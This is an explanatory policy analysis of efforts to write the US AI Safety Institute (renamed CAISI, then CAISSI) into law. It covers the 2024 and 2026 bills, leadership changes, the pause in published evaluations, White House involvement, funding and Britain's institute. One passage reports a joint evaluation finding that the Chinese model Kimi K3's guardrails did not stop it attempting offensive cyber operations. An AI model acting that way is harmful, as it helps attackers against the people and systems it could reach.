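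The Senate bill also made more of the work mandatory. It listed functions that the institute "shall carry out", including assessing AI systems, supporting red-teaming (tests in which experts attack a system to find its flaws), and developing ways to detect AI-generated content. The House bill made most of the center's activities optional, using the word "may", including evaluating what AI systems can do. It did require the Under Secretary to support research on safety risks and to assess how AI could threaten economic or national security.

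The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* criticizes both bills for describing tests too indirectly. The Senate bill, for example, referred to "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on test environments with allies, while the group wanted the AI Safety Institute to run such tests itself. That would also affect staffing, because a handful of officials could support someone else's tests, but running them in-house would take a team of specialists.

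Neither bill gave the institute any new power to enforce rules. Companies would have remained free to refuse it access to their models. The House bill also barred every federal, state, local and tribal agency from regulating a company using information that the company had shared under the bill. The Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to remove this clause, because a test might reveal a danger that regulators needed to act on. The Senate bill had no such ban, but it exempted companies' confidential material from public records requests.

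The Senate bill was also much longer. It included a program of shared testing facilities, AI research prizes, rules for cooperation with other countries and a nonprofit foundation to support NIST. A spokesperson for the House committee's Republican majority told FedScoop that the House bill left out the testing facilities, prizes and international work because NIST could already do those things.

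### Hiring and leadership

Cantwell's original bill required the Under Secretary to appoint a director for the institute and let the director hire as many full-time employees as the director considered appropriate. The version her committee approved dropped both provisions. A later section of that version still refers to "the Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", although the bill no longer created the post.

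The loss mattered less than it may seem, because the original wording let an official decide how many people to employ, as the 1789 act on clerks did. It also set no fixed term for the director and no limits on removal.

The two bills limit how many technical experts all of NIST may hire under a special authority, one to 30 and the other to 15. This authority lets NIST appoint scientists and engineers outside the normal process and set their pay. *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, describes an earlier draft and presents the change as permission for NIST to hire 15 additional experts. The Future of Life Institute misreads the two figures as caps on the AI Safety Institute's staff and argues that both are too low. The AI Safety Institute could have hired any number of other people through normal channels if it had the money.

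The special hiring authority would still have helped the institute compete for researchers with companies that pay far more than the government, but it would not have made staff harder to dismiss. The House bill came closest to protecting staff in its clause on scientific integrity, which required NIST to give the center's employees and others a confidential way to report violations. An employee could have used it to report pressure to change a test result, but not to challenge a layoff.

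### The argument over money

The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill by voice vote on September 11, 2024, two days after he introduced it. Members disagreed mainly about the $10 million. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to delete the figure so that Congress could later provide more, and said the committee was "setting ourselves up to not succeed". She then withdrew the amendment.

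Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, replied that $10 million was "more than enough" for now and that deleting the figure would amount to a blank check. He said the sum was twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work that fiscal year. That comparison makes the bill look more generous than it was, because Congress had already provided $10 million for the institute alone in March, and the bill would have authorized about the same amount again.

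The authorization also would not have provided any money by itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) confirms that the version the House committee approved still authorized $10 million and extended NIST's special hiring authority to 2029. The office found no effect on spending that happens without a yearly appropriation, and it did not estimate how much NIST would spend if Congress appropriated money. It reached the same conclusions about the Senate bill, which authorized nothing for the institute itself. The only amount stated in that bill was for the planned foundation, between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year.

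Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who served on the House's AI task force, told NOTUS that if codifying the institute "doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." He was probably too dismissive, because even an unfunded statute would have taken away the Commerce Secretary's power to abolish the institute.

### The case for a statute

Technology companies and groups that worry about catastrophic risks from AI both campaigned for codification, though they often disagree about regulation. Gastfriend's *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (2024) reports that on July 29, 2024, two days before the Senate committee voted, more than 45 organizations urged Congress to authorize the institute. His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, led the effort with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The House Science Committee's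 *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the House bill's endorsers.

In October the same two groups led a second letter, in which more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities asked Congress to act before the end of the year. The signatories included Amazon, Cisco and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They argued that a law "and the accompanying necessary resources" would give "much needed certainty to NIST's role in AI safety and reliability" (Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). The campaign also pointed out that other countries were setting up their own institutes, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

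A company has more reason to agree on testing procedures with an office it expects to exist in three years, and a researcher has more reason to leave a good job to work there. The Future of Life Institute argued that a statute would let the AI Safety Institute take on longer research projects "without fear of losing executive authorization" before finishing them.

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who joined the Senate bill's sponsors in November, made a more practical argument. He told NOTUS that the government could not afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts, but that all of them could draw on a single group at NIST.

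Some supporters overstated the immediate danger. Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same mistake as the press accounts when he said in October that a president who repealed Biden's order would dismantle the institute. But he was right that a statute would make the institute safer, because either bill would have stopped a Commerce Secretary from dissolving it while the statute lasted.

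The companies' support is weaker evidence that the institute needed a statute than the number of signatures suggests. The bills offered them a federal testing partner that could not compel them to do anything, and the House bill would also have prevented regulators from using what the companies shared. A company could reasonably prefer that arrangement to binding rules even if it thought the institute was secure without a statute.

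### Cruz's amendments and the case against

The main known objections in the Senate came from Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, who wanted the bill to restrict diversity policies. The committee approved the bill on July 31 with at least two of his amendments.

The first would have required the president, within seven days of the bill becoming law, to issue a directive prohibiting federal agencies from taking actions that promoted any of 13 listed ideas. Nine are general statements about race and sex, such as the claim that the United States is fundamentally racist. The other four concern AI directly. For example, agencies would have been barred from encouraging developers to design AI "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts", meaning effects that fall more heavily on one group even though the system treats everyone by the same rules. They would also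 have been barred from recommending that developers check for such effects before releasing a system.

This would have limited the work of the institute that the bill was meant to protect. If a company had asked for advice on testing hiring software that rejected qualified women more often than men, the institute could have measured the difference, but recommending a correction might have violated the directive. The Future of Life Institute warned that the restriction could also hinder research on political bias in AI systems, a subject many conservatives want the government to study.

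Cruz's other amendment applied to fellows, contractors and consultants who work for an agency without being federal employees. They would have had to certify that they would not perform work reserved for government officials, and inspectors general would have had to audit agencies' use of them every year, including who paid them. These rules would have been a nuisance for an institute that relied on outside experts to make up for its small budget, though requiring disclosure of who pays them is reasonable.

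Cruz got these changes but did not join the bill's sponsors. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists nine sponsors by December, four of them Republicans.

After the November election, opponents had a stronger argument about timing. Voters had just chosen a president whose platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Codifying the institute in Biden's last weeks in office would make part of his approach to AI permanent before the new administration could review it. The drafting gives this argument some support. Democratic staff on the House committee told FedScoop that they had "benefited from the AISI releasing a vision document" when they wrote the bill. The Senate bill also kept the name Biden's officials had chosen.

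The House bill's Republican sponsors had tried to answer these concerns by dropping the word "safety" from the name, giving the center an end date and ruling out new regulation. Lucas said the AI bills his committee approved that day "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the bill but was disappointed by the new name, which she thought would cause confusion at home and abroad.

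Either bill would have left most decisions to Trump's appointees. His Under Secretary could have chosen the center's leaders, decided which risks to study and kept the staff small. The charge of entrenchment is therefore fairly weak. The same discretion means the bills would have done little to protect the institute's existing work, since a new administration could have dropped projects it disliked.

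### How the bills died

The sponsors had only a few weeks after the election to reconcile two different bills. Future of Life Institute analysts urged the House and Senate to combine the best parts of both. If they had to choose one, the analysts preferred the Senate bill, despite Cruz's amendment. House Democratic staff had said in September that the differences were "nothing we can't address in conference", where the two chambers negotiate a common text.

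The best opportunity was the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes it every year, so members often try to attach unrelated bills that would struggle to get their own vote. "I'm very optimistic," Obernolte told NOTUS, adding that at least part of his bill would move, whether through the defense act, on its own or in some other way. Lieu was more cautious and thought there was "a reasonable shot".

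Cruz was in a strong position by then. Negotiators on the defense act usually leave out an unrelated bill if senior members of the committee with jurisdiction over it object. A separate Senate vote late in the session would have needed either the consent of every senator or several days of scarce debate time. Republicans had also won control of the Senate, and Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, so he could expect to write his own version in January and had little reason to accept Cantwell's in December. However, no public vote shows that he blocked the bill, and the lack of time and the differences between the two texts might have been enough to stop it.

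On December 18, 2024, the Senate passed the final defense act without either bill. Party leaders had attached many unrelated measures to a large year-end spending deal, but it collapsed the same day after Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked it. Congress passed a much shorter spending law instead. It's unclear whether the institute's supporters could have added their bill to the longer package, but it was the last large bill they might have used.

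Also on December 18, Cantwell sent her bill to the full Senate, more than four months after her committee had approved it. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists no action after the bill went onto the Senate's calendar that day. The House bill had not moved since the committee vote in September, according to the American Institute of Physics' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. Both bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The House Science Committee did not approve another bill by Obernolte to put the institute into law until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

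## What the institute has lost without a statute, and what a statute would have prevented

After the 2024 bills expired, the AI Safety Institute entered the second Trump administration as an executive-created body without a statute. By December 2026 it had lost the executive order behind its first tasks, two names, two directors, and some of its freedom to publish. It still legally existed, had a budget of about $10 million a year, and issued guidance. A statute would have blocked the renamings and prevented the Commerce Secretary from closing the institute, though he kept it open anyway. The 2024 bills would have offered little protection against most of what happened.

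### From AISI to CAISI

The institute stayed open when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. NIST reportedly planned a mass firing the next month, which was a more direct threat because many employees of such a young institute were probably still on probation. The reported figure of 500 covered all of NIST, so it doesn't show how many people at the institute lost their jobs.

In his order of February 11, Trump also told agencies to start their layoffs with offices whose functions no law required, which included the institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless kept it, and in June 2025 he "re-established" it, in NIST's word, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026), though the institute had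 no power to regulate anyone.

Lutnick could also give the institute new work, because no law listed its functions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's functions under its current name. The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign AI systems for hidden flaws, and is supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The word "safety" doesn't appear in the list, and neither do methods for detecting AI-generated content, which the 2024 Senate bill would have required the institute to develop.

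Much of the technical work is similar to what the institute did under Biden. The administration also gave it new jobs. Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it to work with American developers, and an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, has it help evaluate AI products that agencies may use. This work probably explains the institute's survival better than its legal position does. The Minority Business Development Agency, part of the same department, had a statute, yet the department under Lutnick tried twice to lay off nearly all its staff.

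The institute was renamed a second time in autumn 2026. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to ABC News, and federal offices began to adopt it. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and last changed on September 30, 2026. By October 12 the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name seems to be part of a change of vocabulary across the agency, and to have affected the institute's work less than the first renaming did.

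### Two directors in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to direct the institute, then changed its mind within days. Accounts differ on whether he had already started. ABC News reports that the administration hired and then fired him, while The Daily Signal describes a change of plan about whom to appoint.

His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that officials confirmed his resignation on July 20. But in a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, cited public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men, and he asked for the reasons. The two accounts may describe the same event, since an official can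 resign under pressure.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the institute (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November. The arrangement keeps the institute running, but Raman also has the rest of NIST to manage. An acting head is in a poor position to recruit scientists or negotiate a long testing agreement with a company, since a permanent successor might have other plans.

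### The halt to published evaluations

In June 2026 administration officials told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order Trump signed on June 2. It came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

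Holding back some test results can be reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model found a flaw in widely used software could help attackers before anyone had fixed it. But that risk is a reason to remove dangerous details from a report or delay it, and doesn't obviously justify pausing all public reviews.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks, in a letter that the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) released on June 30. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) called on the administration to let the institute resume publishing, arguing that more research by its experts would help American companies that build AI models and the benchmarks for testing them. He addressed the letter to two White House officials and only copied Lutnick, whose department runs the institute.

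Khanna asked about the halt in August. He also asked why the institute had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies, and complained that it was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI systems manipulate content. He set a September 1 deadline for answers.

ABC News's report in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST's list of the institute's publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and its successor, GLM-5.3, released on August 14. Between those assessments, the list has a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute. This is probably the evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, that Khanna cited in his letter. He quoted its finding that Kimi K3's guardrails did not prevent the model from attempting offensive cyber operations.

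The institute has also continued to publish guidance. The same list includes recommended practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI systems, and a draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

Publication therefore resumed, at least in part. The model evaluations that followed the June order seem to concern Chinese systems, while the institute's tests of American companies' models are still not public. It is hard to say how much the public lost. In the year before the halt, the institute had already published more about Chinese models than American ones, including two evaluations of DeepSeek models. But in its early work it tested a model jointly with the British institute before the model's release, and reports of that kind would be the most useful for judging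 new American systems.

### Reporting to the White House

The White House has also taken a larger part in running the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

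Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, which would have been around April 2026, when the administration dropped Burns. Budd addressed his letter to the same two officials. ABC News later reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that people at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told ABC News that officials close to the president might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the White House could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, because an adviser to the president can get other agencies to cooperate with a small testing unit much faster than a NIST scientist can, but can also tell the unit which results to withhold. The institute has little protection against such instructions, since its parent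 agency answers to a cabinet secretary who reportedly invited the White House to get involved.

An informal arrangement is hard for Congress to oversee. If the president had signed an order transferring the institute, lawmakers could have read it and asked which powers had moved. They have much less to examine when an official is still on NIST's organization chart but takes instructions from Kratsios.

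### Funding

The institute's budget has hardly changed since 2024. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. That is a maximum, so NIST could spend less on the institute.

Level funding buys less each year as salaries and computing costs rise. Meanwhile, the companies the institute tests have grown enormously, and so has the range of abilities it has to measure. OpenAI, among others, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. OpenAI has an interest in a well-regarded federal tester, but it also knows what competent testing costs.

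### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed writing the institute into law several times in 2026. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) revived the 2024 Senate bill, this time with the Republican Todd Young as lead sponsor and Maria Cantwell as a cosponsor. In April, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte included the institute in the House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a long bill that the House referred to seven committees. Obernolte then introduced a narrower bill, the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which advanced furthest.

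| | Senate bill (S. 3952) | First House bill (H.R. 8516) | Second House bill (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | February 26 | April 27 | June 18 |
| Lead sponsor | Todd Young | Ted Lieu | Jay Obernolte |
| Name for the institute | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Time allowed to set it up | 90 days | No deadline, and only if Congress provides money | 60 days |

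The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chairs. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reports that objections from Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans helped keep the 2024 version out of that year's defense act. The new bill partly accommodates Cruz. It uses the name that Lutnick gave the institute, and it keeps a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows, the subject of one of Cruz's amendments. Its table of contents lists no section for his other amendment, the directive against diversity policies.

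The House Science Committee records that it approved Obernolte's second bill on June 25 by 29 votes to 0. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the institute, twice its current budget, from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. He withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figures.

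The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, also favored more money, but he wanted to authorize the institute in a way that would not "undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work on the amount before the bill went further. This suggests that funding was still the difficult part, as it had been in 2024. But by 2026 the committee was debating whether $20 million was too little, while its previous chair had thought $10 million was more than enough.

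Other proposals would make the institute part of a larger scheme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would establish the institute in statute, set rules for advanced AI models, and override many state AI laws. Three further proposals would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

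The annual defense act was again the most obvious way to pass a codification bill late in the year. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains many measures unrelated to military policy, including divisions on water projects and forests. It would also codify another expert body, the Defense Department's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. None of the act's nine divisions is named for AI, but the last one, "Other Matters", could still contain a provision on the institute, so the division titles don't show whether the act would codify the institute.

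Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire, as the 2024 bills did. Supporters will then have to introduce a new version in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

### Which losses a statute would have prevented

For each loss, the table shows what would have happened if one of the earlier bills had been law at the time. "Barred" means the clause would have made the action unlawful. "Challengeable" means someone could have argued in court that the action left required work undone. "Untouched" means officials could still have done the same thing.

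| Loss | Result under a statute | Relevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked, January 2025 | Untouched, but any duties in the statute would have remained | 2024 Senate bill: functions the institute "shall carry out" |
| Dismissals at NIST, early 2025 | Untouched unless too few people remained to do required work | 2024 bills: no minimum staff |
| New list of functions, June 2025 | Challengeable under the 2024 Senate bill, mostly untouched under the House bill | Senate: "shall carry out"; House: most activities optional |
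| Renamings, June 2025 and autumn 2026 | Barred | All the bills: the name of the body |
| Director dropped, April 2026 | Untouched | 2024 House bill: NIST's head runs it or chooses who does; Senate bill: head not specified |
| No permanent director since July 2026 | Untouched | The same clause in the House bill |
| Public model reports paused, June 2026 | Probably untouched | 2026 Senate bill: NIST's director "may" release aggregated information |
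| Informal reporting to the White House | Untouched, though a formal transfer would have been barred | Bills of both years: NIST's head must set up the body |
| Budget still about $10 million | Untouched | House bills: $10 million authorized in 2024, $20 million a year in 2026 |

Obernolte's second House bill, from June, would probably have had much the same results. It names the institute, sets a deadline for establishing it, and authorizes more money. The committee's substitute text (House Science Committee, 2026) shows that, like his and Lieu's April bill, it would add a new section 5304 to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The April bill lists activities that the institute "may" carry out and lets NIST's director, or someone the director picks, lead it. If the June bill kept that approach, most of the institute's work would remain optional.

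The bills would clearly have barred only the renamings, which matter least of the institute's losses. It's hard to think of anyone who could have sued over them, because a scientist whose office has a new name has suffered no injury that a court would recognize. Officials could also have kept the statutory name on legal documents and used another everywhere else.

The new list of functions is more important. Under the 2024 Senate bill, Lutnick could have added work on foreign models, but he could not lawfully have dropped work on detecting AI-generated content. To challenge the omission in court, someone would still have needed to show that it injured them. The states that sued over the Minority Business Development Agency and the library agency had lost grants and services, but the AI institute gives no large grants and tests models by voluntary agreement. A company that had relied on a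 promised test might have a claim, but it would have good commercial reasons not to sue the department that regulates its exports.

A statute would have changed almost nothing for the directors. The 2024 House bill allowed NIST's head to run the institute personally, as Raman has done since July, so a situation that looks like neglect would have complied with the law. Congress could have included a fixed term and limits on removal. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could challenge such limits for an official inside a cabinet department, and few people would expect a unit of this size to win.

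The halt to publication is the loss that a better statute could most plausibly have prevented. The 2026 Senate bill requires the institute to assess AI systems and to publish cybersecurity tools and methods, but not to publish the results of its assessments. Suppose Congress had instead required a public summary within 60 days of each completed evaluation, with an exception for details that could help an attacker. The June instruction would then have conflicted with the law as soon as the first deadline passed. Officials could have overused the exception, but they would have had to justify each omission instead of stopping all the reports at once.

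A statute would have limited White House control only in part. Moving statutory duties out of a department takes an act of Congress, so the president could not have transferred the institute's testing to Kratsios's office by order. But no clause in the bills stops a NIST employee from taking advice from a White House official, or prevents three people from changing jobs. The 2026 Senate bill contains one useful barrier. If a company gives the institute material marked as confidential, only the company and the institute may see it. Kratsios and Cairncross could still discuss test results with the staff, but they could not read the company's confidential files unless they counted as part of the institute.

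An authorization of $20 million would help supporters argue for a larger appropriation, but Congress could still provide $10 million, or nothing.

The institute has so far survived without a statute, but the risk of closure could still have been large, so statutory protection against it has some value. Without that protection, the institute's supporters have been relying on the administration's continued interest in testing foreign models and having a contact for AI companies.

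A statute might also have had effects that this comparison misses. Burns or Fall might have found it easier to resist instructions if they could point to a list of legal duties, Congress might have asked about the reports sooner, and employees might have been more willing to stay. All three are plausible, but the Minority Business Development Agency has a statute and still lost about half its staff in 2025 despite court protection, so there is little reason to expect a large effect on staffing.

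### What a statute could cost

A statute can tie an institute to the wrong work. The 2026 Senate bill defines the institute's mission as helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, and lists 17 functions. Some are close to the institute's present work, such as testing existing evaluation methods and examining safeguards against biological weapons. Others have little to do with that work. The institute would have to draw up a list of occupations that need AI training, examine weaknesses in the supply of computer chips, and look for ways to use AI against fraud.

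If the institute divided its present budget equally, each of these functions would get less than $600,000 a year. It would not divide the money that way, and it could do some of the tasks with a short report. But a required report on occupations could take people away from testing models, and a director would have less freedom to concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities. Without a statute, an official can quickly drop a useless task, but the same freedom let Lutnick rewrite the functions in 2025. Supporters of codification have to decide whether they worry more about keeping useless tasks or about another such rewrite.

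The confidentiality clause also has a drawback. The institute works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on tests related to national security. The Senate bill would let the institute share a company's confidential information with other agencies only after combining it with other information and removing anything that identified the company. That would reassure companies that share unreleased models. But it could also prevent the institute from warning the Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear weapons laboratories, that a particular model gave useful help with a weapon, if the evidence came from confidential files. The clause might also give officials a legal argument for withholding reports on American models from the public.

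The cap on technical experts could limit hiring, but the effect depends on how Congress writes the final clause. Roll Call describes a cap on how many such experts the institute itself could hire, while the similar limits in the 2024 bills covered all of NIST and applied only to a special hiring procedure. A number that seemed generous in 2026 could also be far too low by 2032, the last year of the bill's authorization.

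The $20 million authorization could become a ceiling in the same way. Congress could still appropriate more, but opponents of a larger budget could say Congress had already settled the amount. Obernolte's failed attempt to write in $100 million suggests he saw this problem.

Codification can also come tied to measures that some of its supporters oppose. The Obernolte–Trahan draft combines it with limits on state AI laws. Someone who wants a permanent institute but thinks the states are doing more than Congress to control AI could reasonably reject the whole package. A separate bill, like the one the House committee approved, avoids that choice, but companies and lawmakers whose main aim is to override the states have less reason to support it.

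Finally, a statute passed now would protect the institute in its current form. A 2024 statute would have protected a safety institute from a skeptical new administration, but the institute's mission is now narrower, and a statute passed in late 2026 could protect that mission from a later administration that wanted to widen it. The Senate bill explicitly gives NIST's director no new enforcement powers. A later president could not add any by order and would need Congress to change the law.

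### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute is a useful comparison because it began at about the same time as the American one and does similar work. The British government set it up inside its science department in November 2023, without an act of Parliament. The executive also created the American institute.

The American institute's budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The $20 million in the House bill would be only a quarter of that, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Obernolte's $100 million amendment would have given the American institute the larger budget.

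A founding statute cannot explain the difference in money, because neither institute began with one. The British government decided it wanted a large testing body and paid for it. Later ministers can reverse a decision like that, as they often did with earlier executive agencies.

Britain has also renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The change in name and emphasis was similar to the American one in 2025, but the British institute still had a larger budget than its American counterpart. This is some evidence that renaming an institute does little harm by itself, and that funding and the government's attitude matter more.

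The two institutes' joint work may give the American one a little protection that no statute provides. When they test a model together, British officials also know the results, and an American instruction to withhold a report doesn't bind them. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 became public during the summer when the White House was restricting American reports, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so this is weak evidence of what would happen with an American one. The British institute also depends on American companies for early access to their models and on its American partner's goodwill, so it would have its own reasons to withhold a report that Washington wanted kept private.
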